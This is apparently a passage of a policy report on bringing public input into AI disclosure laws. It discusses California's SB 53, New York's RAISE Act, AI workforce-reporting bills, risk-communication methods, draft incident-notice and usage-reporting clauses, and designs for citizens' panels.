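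Neither a bill nor a voluntary agreement has to go through public notice and comment. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of federal AI legislation before introducing the FRONTIER Act, giving outsiders a chance to object, but members of Congress don't have to answer objections. No agency had to invite comments on the White House accord of September 2026.

### Openings in the existing laws

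SB 53 lets the public report incidents, which follows the working group's advice. The group had recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, because each might notice things the other missed. But members of the public must explain why the event meets the legal definition of an incident and say whether it involved a model the company was using internally, which they would rarely know.

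The Office of Emergency Services can also ignore these reports, and its first annual report, due on 1 January 2027, only has to cover the incidents it has reviewed. If officials never open a nurse's report, it won't be counted, so the annual report may not show how many people have used the channel.

The law's other opening for public input is the yearly review of its definitions, and opponents of the bill weakened that too. Under the July version of the bill, the attorney general would have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Californian agencies must normally publish a draft regulation, accept comments for at least 45 days and respond to each objection. The September amendments replaced this power with recommendations from the Department of Technology, which don't require any of those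 steps. The change probably removed the only part of the disclosure rules that would have regularly required officials to respond to the public.

Even the July version would have let the public comment only on which companies the law covered, not on what they had to disclose. The department's first recommendations are also due on 1 January 2027.

One part of SB 53 reserves places for workers and consumers. If the legislature provides the money, a 14-member group will plan CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for AI research. Three members will represent affected workers, and three will come from stakeholder groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists. Legislators could have created a similar group to advise on disclosure.

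New York offers the most promising opportunity for public input, because its new AI office may consider additional publication requirements. State agencies there must generally publish a proposed rule, allow 60 days for comments and publish an assessment of them. A hospital could use that procedure to ask for a plain-language warning in an outbreak, and the office would have to address the request even if it refused.

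### Did public alarm do the work?

Public worry about AI might have influenced these laws even without any consultation. Polls show wide support for regulating AI, and politicians read polls. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* cited polling of Newsom's Democratic constituents as a reason he might sign SB 53. The bill had also passed the state Senate by 37 votes to none.

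The Senate vote is weaker evidence than it looks because it came before the July amendments, when the bill was still largely about whistleblowers and public computing. The Assembly committee's 10–0 vote in July is better evidence, since Wiener had added the disclosure duties by then.

Public concern was not enough to stop Newsom from vetoing SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53. A poll for one of SB 1047's backers found that 77% of Californians supported making companies test AI models for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it much less favourably in its own poll and found only 28% in favour. Public opinion probably did not change enough in a year to explain the different outcomes, but SB 53 was much narrower and less expensive for companies.

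Public alarm also doesn't easily explain the content of SB 53, which covers none of the three fears that most Americans share. ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Californian branch of the Service Employees International Union represent people who have those fears, but they backed the bill even though it did nothing specific about children or jobs. They may have seen it as a first step, or agreed that catastrophic risks needed attention.

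Public alarm more plausibly helped determine whether California would have a law at all. In his 2024 veto message, Newsom wrote that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and he commissioned the working group as he rejected the bill. If voters hadn't cared, he could have stopped at the veto. But general alarm gave legislators little guidance about what companies should publish. Pollsters had asked whether people wanted AI regulated, but apparently not whether they wanted to read companies' assessments of their internal models. Legislators could therefore make those assessments confidential without contradicting the polls.

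## How could public input become a disclosure rule?

New York's AI office may add publication requirements under the RAISE Act, but a comment such as "I'm afraid AI will take my job" doesn't specify anything a company could publish. Officials would first have to work out what the speaker needs to know, who has that information, and what someone could publish. Risk communication researchers have a method for the early part of this work. They have mostly used it to write leaflets about hazards such as radon and flooding.

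### What people believe and what they need to know

In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) argue that a message about a risk should focus on what people need to know but don't already. They complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what to tell the public, then have a committee approve the draft without testing it on readers.

M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the mental-models method as an alternative. A mental model is a person's working idea of how something happens, such as how a gas gets into a house. Issues in Science and Technology's *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* sets out five steps:

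1. Ask the intended readers what they are trying to decide, and ask scientists what they know that bears on it.
2. Draw the science as a diagram, with arrows running from each factor to the outcomes it affects.
3. Interview readers at length about the subjects in the diagram, letting them use their own words.
4. Compare their beliefs with the diagram, and add anything important that the experts left out.
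5. Write a message that fills the gaps in readers' knowledge, and test it on people like them.

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, in *Risk Communication*, also include a questionnaire after the interviews, which shows how common each belief is.

Householders can easily fix a problem with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into homes from the ground, but interviews in one study found that people thought of it as lasting contamination, like toxic waste. A leaflet that gave only the cancer risk would have frightened these readers without telling them that they could fix the problem. Interviews can also correct the experts. Researchers in Kenya who wanted to know why farmers rejected a disinfectant dip for chicken carcasses learned that shoppers didn't want dipped chicken because they feared the chemicals.

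The evidence for the method is weaker than its reputation suggests. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review based on searches in 2014, found more than 100 papers that used the method, but only 12 that compared the finished message with another one. All 12 found some benefit, most often in what readers knew. Only five assigned readers at random, and only four tested the message on its intended users. Each of the seven American studies involved at least one of the method's inventors.

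### Two fears in people's own words

Two invented examples illustrate the process. A freelance translator tells officials that AI will take her job. A hospital patient tells them that an AI agent might get into his medical records.

Officials should write down both fears in people's own words, then ask what each person imagines happening. The translator may expect to keep working, but to spend her days correcting a machine's drafts for half the pay. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that experts think changes in people's tasks at work may be a bigger shift than mass unemployment. An official who filed her answer under "unemployment" would then collect the wrong figures. If officials filed the patient's fear under "data breach", they might leave it to breach-notification laws, which generally don't cover a break-in that exposes no personal information.

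The next step is to find a decision that the information could change, since Fung, Graham and Weil found that disclosure works only when it fits into people's decisions. To decide whether to retrain or specialise in work such as court documents, the translator needs to know which kinds of translation customers are giving to AI and how quickly that is growing. The patient can't do much, but the hospital's staff can fix the flaw, check what the agent read and warn him, so the useful question is how soon they will find out.

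A disclosure rule can't settle some questions, because companies don't know the answers. The translator really wants to know whether she will have work in five years, and a company required to tell her would be guessing.

### Who holds the answer?

An AI developer can see that a business customer used the developer's model to translate 10,000 contracts, but not whether the customer used to pay a translator for such work. The customer knows that, and government statisticians can measure what happened to translators' work overall.

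American politicians have mostly sought this information from employers and statisticians. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025) announced a bill that would make major companies report layoffs linked to AI. In March his office (2026) described a letter that proposed adding questions about AI to official labour surveys. New York's legislature has passed a reporting duty for employers, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). California has enacted a narrower duty to notify workers, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. A separate federal bill would collect data on how people use AI.

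| Measure | Who reports | What they report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal) | Major companies and federal agencies | Layoffs and displacement, every quarter | Bill |
| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Employers with more than 50 staff, and all listed companies | Estimates of jobs lost and gained and of changes in hours, every year | Passed the legislature in June 2026 |
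| Notice law (California) | Employers | Written notice to workers if AI is responsible for mass layoffs | Signed in September 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act (federal) | Organisations that volunteer | Which tasks people use AI for, where, and how this changes | Bill |

In August the New York bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

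The first three measures would miss the freelance translator, because she has clients instead of an employer. The fourth might help her, since Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers* lists task-level use among the data that companies could submit. But FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* notes that officials could not draw an "adverse inference" from a refusal to take part. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill, which suggests that they would volunteer some data, though they might resist a compulsory version.

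Kolt and colleagues would send usage trends only to governments, because they consider such information commercially sensitive. But Anthropic already publishes such figures, so a developer can release totals without exposing its customers.

Answering the patient takes information from both the developer, whose logs show what the agent did, and the hospital, which knows whose records were on the system. Kolt and colleagues don't list affected organisations among those who should receive incident reports, so a private hospital would learn of an incident only if a recipient told it. Even an honest developer may not notice an incident for weeks, as happened with the Medicare portal.

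### A number, a format and a deadline

For the translator, the developer could report what share of its business customers' use is translation, and how that share has changed. The measure has to leave out irrelevant use. Suppose a model handles 2 million translation requests in one quarter and 4 million in the next, but 1.9 million of the extra requests come from tourists reading menus. The total doubles, but translators may have lost hardly any work. Counting business accounts separately would help, though that count would still include translators who use the model themselves.

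Employers' figures have a different weakness, because an employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or leave AI out to avoid bad publicity. This could affect answers to the New York bill's question about how many people lost their jobs "in whole or in part" because of AI. National Law Review cites a tracker that had recorded 267 rounds of layoffs by July 2026, with AI or automation named as a cause in 56% of them, but that percentage depends on how companies chose to explain the layoffs.

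The obvious measure for the patient is how long the developer takes to tell the hospital after suspecting a break-in. A legal deadline has to start from suspicion, because nobody can report a break-in they haven't noticed. But the notice should also say when the break-in began, so that anyone can calculate the full delay.

The format of a disclosure should depend on how people will use it. A quarterly table lets the translator see a trend, while reports tied to model releases would arrive at irregular intervals. The hospital needs a direct message to a named person, followed by a public summary once it has fixed the security flaw.

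A popular disclosure requirement can fail at this stage. New York's legislature voted almost unanimously to make generative AI services display a notice that their output may be inaccurate. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She objected that its "one-size-fits-all approach" covered artistic work that isn't meant to be factual and so might violate constitutional protections for speech. Trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill, although ChatGPT already shows such a warning. A rule limited to particular facts and companies would avoid Hochul's objection to the bill's breadth, but companies could still challenge it as forced speech.

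### Testing the text on readers

Researchers can begin with a think-aloud test, in which readers say what they're thinking as they read a draft. This shows which words they misread and what they looked for but couldn't find. Researchers can then run a larger experiment to check whether the text helps readers complete a task.

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested a short card against a full report on the risks and benefits of an AI system. The 235 participants included AI developers, compliance specialists and a sample of Americans matched to the population on age, sex and race. Each participant used one of the two documents to write an email for or against the system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. The researchers, most of whom work at Nokia Bell Labs, designed the card they tested, so an independent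 test would be useful.

A clear text can still leave people unsure what to do. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave 500 people either a standard disclaimer or a set of cards explaining the risks of using chatbots for health information. The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of the disclaimer group trusted chatbots more than the average person who saw the cards did. Cards written specifically about health reduced trust further. But overall, the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Compared with the disclaimer group, confidence was higher among card readers who knew more about AI and lower among those who disliked analytical thinking.

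Lower trust may have been an improvement, since the people who understood chatbots least had trusted them most. But a regulator that measured only trust would have missed the problem with confidence. It should ask a translator whether she can tell from the table which part of her trade is shrinking, and ask a hospital's night manager which system she should disconnect according to the notice.

After these steps, the two illustrative clauses might read:

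- Every quarter, a large frontier developer shall publish the share of its business customers' use that consists of each occupation's main tasks, and the change since the previous quarter, with a plain-language summary.
- Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that its model entered another organisation's system without permission, a large frontier developer shall tell that organisation's registered contact when the entry began, which system was involved, and what the model read, copied or changed.

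The officials would then reply to the people they consulted. Suppose the translator had asked for usage figures, a forecast of job losses, and compensation. The officials could tell her that the rule includes the figures, that no developer can supply a reliable forecast, and that only the legislature can provide compensation. If they wrote only that "respondents raised concerns about employment", she couldn't tell whether anyone had understood her.

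### Does a duty to respond work?

A duty to respond makes it harder to ignore people quietly, but there is little evidence that it changes decisions. In England and Wales, coroners send reports to organisations that could prevent further deaths. Each organisation has 56 days to say what it will do or why it will do nothing. Organisations face no penalty for not replying, and many have replied late or not at all. The Chief Coroner now publishes the names of those that don't reply.

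A reply also can't undo all the damage done by a refusal. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) gave 3,102 Belgians descriptions of different ways of making a decision. Compared with when politicians decided without a citizens' panel, political support was higher when the government adopted all of a panel's advice and lower when it adopted none. The experiment leaves open how much a good explanation would reduce that loss of support.

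The content of a company's reply to the public probably matters more than its invitation to take part. In *The responsibility to inform*, Xu and Dong (2026) showed 270 people in the United States and 275 in China messages from an AI company that varied in transparency. More transparent messages made people more willing to use the company's product, partly because the company seemed to offer substantial information and accept responsibility. Whether people thought the company welcomed participation made no detectable difference. But willingness to use a product is a poor measure of good disclosure, and a company could increase it by sounding accountable.

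### Time and money

Anthropic released new Claude models in February, May, August, September, October and November 2025. The OECD's figures suggest that a citizens' assembly takes about 47 weeks from first meeting to last, so one that began in early January would have finished after all six releases.

A standing panel could be ready when a question arises. NICE, which advises on health treatments in England, set up a Citizens Council of 30 people in 2002 to advise on questions of value, such as whether age should affect who gets treatment. It used the council's views in general guidance that applied to many drugs, so the council didn't have to meet for each one. A panel on AI could similarly settle what every incident notice must contain. But researchers who studied the council's first meetings found little real deliberation until the organisers improved the format, and long-serving members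 can come to think like the officials they advise. The evidence that a standing panel saves time is therefore stronger than the evidence that its members keep an ordinary person's view.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for companies than for regulators. Climate Assembly UK had a budget of about £520,000, or £4,800 for each of its 108 members, and the French climate convention had roughly ten times that budget. The British assembly's budget was less than 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which a developer becomes "large" under the state laws. Legislators could pay for a panel with a small levy on developers.

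Online meetings might reduce the cost. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a €1 million British trial with two local councils. In Camden, more than 1,200 residents answered a question about social care, and 41 of them, chosen by lottery, discussed it in three online sessions. Organisers can afford only so many human facilitators, so participants also tried running discussions themselves, with software prompting people who hadn't spoken. Between 83% and 93% felt they had a chance to speak, but there were long silences, and several people found even 10 to 15 minutes too long. Demos, which helped run the trial, considers the case for doing without facilitators unproven.

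### Who speaks for people in other countries?

A global lottery represents most countries badly. The Global Assembly of 2021, which discussed climate change, had 100 members from 49 countries, chosen largely by where the world's population lives. Each member stood for about 79 million people. Australia has about 26 million, so a lottery for 100 seats based purely on population would include no Australians about seven times in ten. Such an assembly could discuss general principles, but it would be a poor way to learn what Services Australia needed after an agent broke into its portal.

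For a specific disclosure, organisers could instead ask the exposed organisations in each country, and hold a few national panels to see whether ordinary people's needs differ. Meta's chatbot forums show that organisers can ask samples of people in several countries the same question. Nobody has shown that governments would accept the results as representing people in countries without a panel, and a regulator in New York would have no mandate from Australians even if it consulted them.

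### What if the answer has to stay secret?

Participants don't need dangerous details to decide what kinds of information people should receive. A panel could work through a fictional outbreak and say what a hospital would need to know on the first day. Experts with access to the real evidence could check whether any of that information would help an attacker. Emergency services often rehearse with fictional cases, but AI regulators don't appear to have used them to write disclosure rules.

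Secrecy can also have an end date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and makers fix most flaws within that time. A hospital could have a fixed period to repair its system before the public summary appears. This remedy is well tested for software flaws, but it wouldn't suit instructions for making a pathogen, which would be just as dangerous after 90 days.

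### People get tired of being asked

If five developers each consult hospitals about every new model, hospital staff will soon stop answering. Small organisations may not answer even once. Researchers in one study from the mental-models review surveyed small companies about chemical risks and got replies from 7% to 12%, which they attributed partly to tight profit margins. Freelance translators would have similar reasons to ignore a long questionnaire.

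Tom Clark (2008) interviewed researchers about why groups they had studied stopped cooperating. The researchers blamed the time and cost of taking part and the lack of any visible change. The best remedy is therefore to pay participants, run one consultation for all the developers, and show what came of the last consultation before starting another. Payment is routine in citizens' assemblies. The other two measures are sensible given what Clark heard, but we can't tell from his interviews how much they would help.

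### Developer, regulator or independent body?

| Who asks | Main advantage | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the data and can change its models | Gains from asking questions that are cheap to answer |
| Regulator | Can turn the answers into a rule | May avoid subjects that reveal its own failures |
| Independent body | Has no product to sell and no rule to defend | Depends on whoever appoints and funds it |

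Partnership on AI's *Developers and Deployers New to Public Engagement* recommends that developers use methods such as standing community advisory boards, and says companies often treat engagement as a bottleneck. It also says engagement will bring companies stronger customer relationships and wider adoption of their products. Those are legitimate business aims, but a company pursuing them has little reason to ask whether it should publish embarrassing information.

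A 2002 Canadian law placed the duty to consult on an industry. It required nuclear waste producers to set up an organisation to study how to manage the waste, consult the public on the options and summarise the comments for the government, which then decided. The consultation took about three years. Critics objected that it treated the future of nuclear power, and therefore whether to produce more waste, as outside its remit.

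A regulator can act on public input, but it may lose the staff who know how to gather it. The US Food and Drug Administration began building a risk-communication programme in 2003 and later added an advisory committee. By 2023, according to Issues in Science and Technology, it had disbanded the team of social scientists who supported the work, and the committee hadn't met for five years. A statute could require New York's AI office to keep such staff, though legislators would still have to fund them.

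France's National Commission for Public Debate is the closest precedent for an independent body. It organises debates on large construction projects, and the project's owner, a company or public body, pays most of the cost. After the commission publishes its report, the owner has three months to say publicly whether it will go ahead and what it will change. An independent body therefore runs the debate and the owner must respond, but the decision stays with someone who can be held responsible for it. In a version for AI, an independent body would consult the translator and the hospital, the regulator would write the clauses and reply, and developers would supply data and money without choosing the questions.

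Independence alone doesn't make people believe that a decision is still open. When the commission held a national debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, protesters disrupted the meetings so badly that it cancelled some. The protesters argued that the debate was a sham because the government had already committed to developing the technology.
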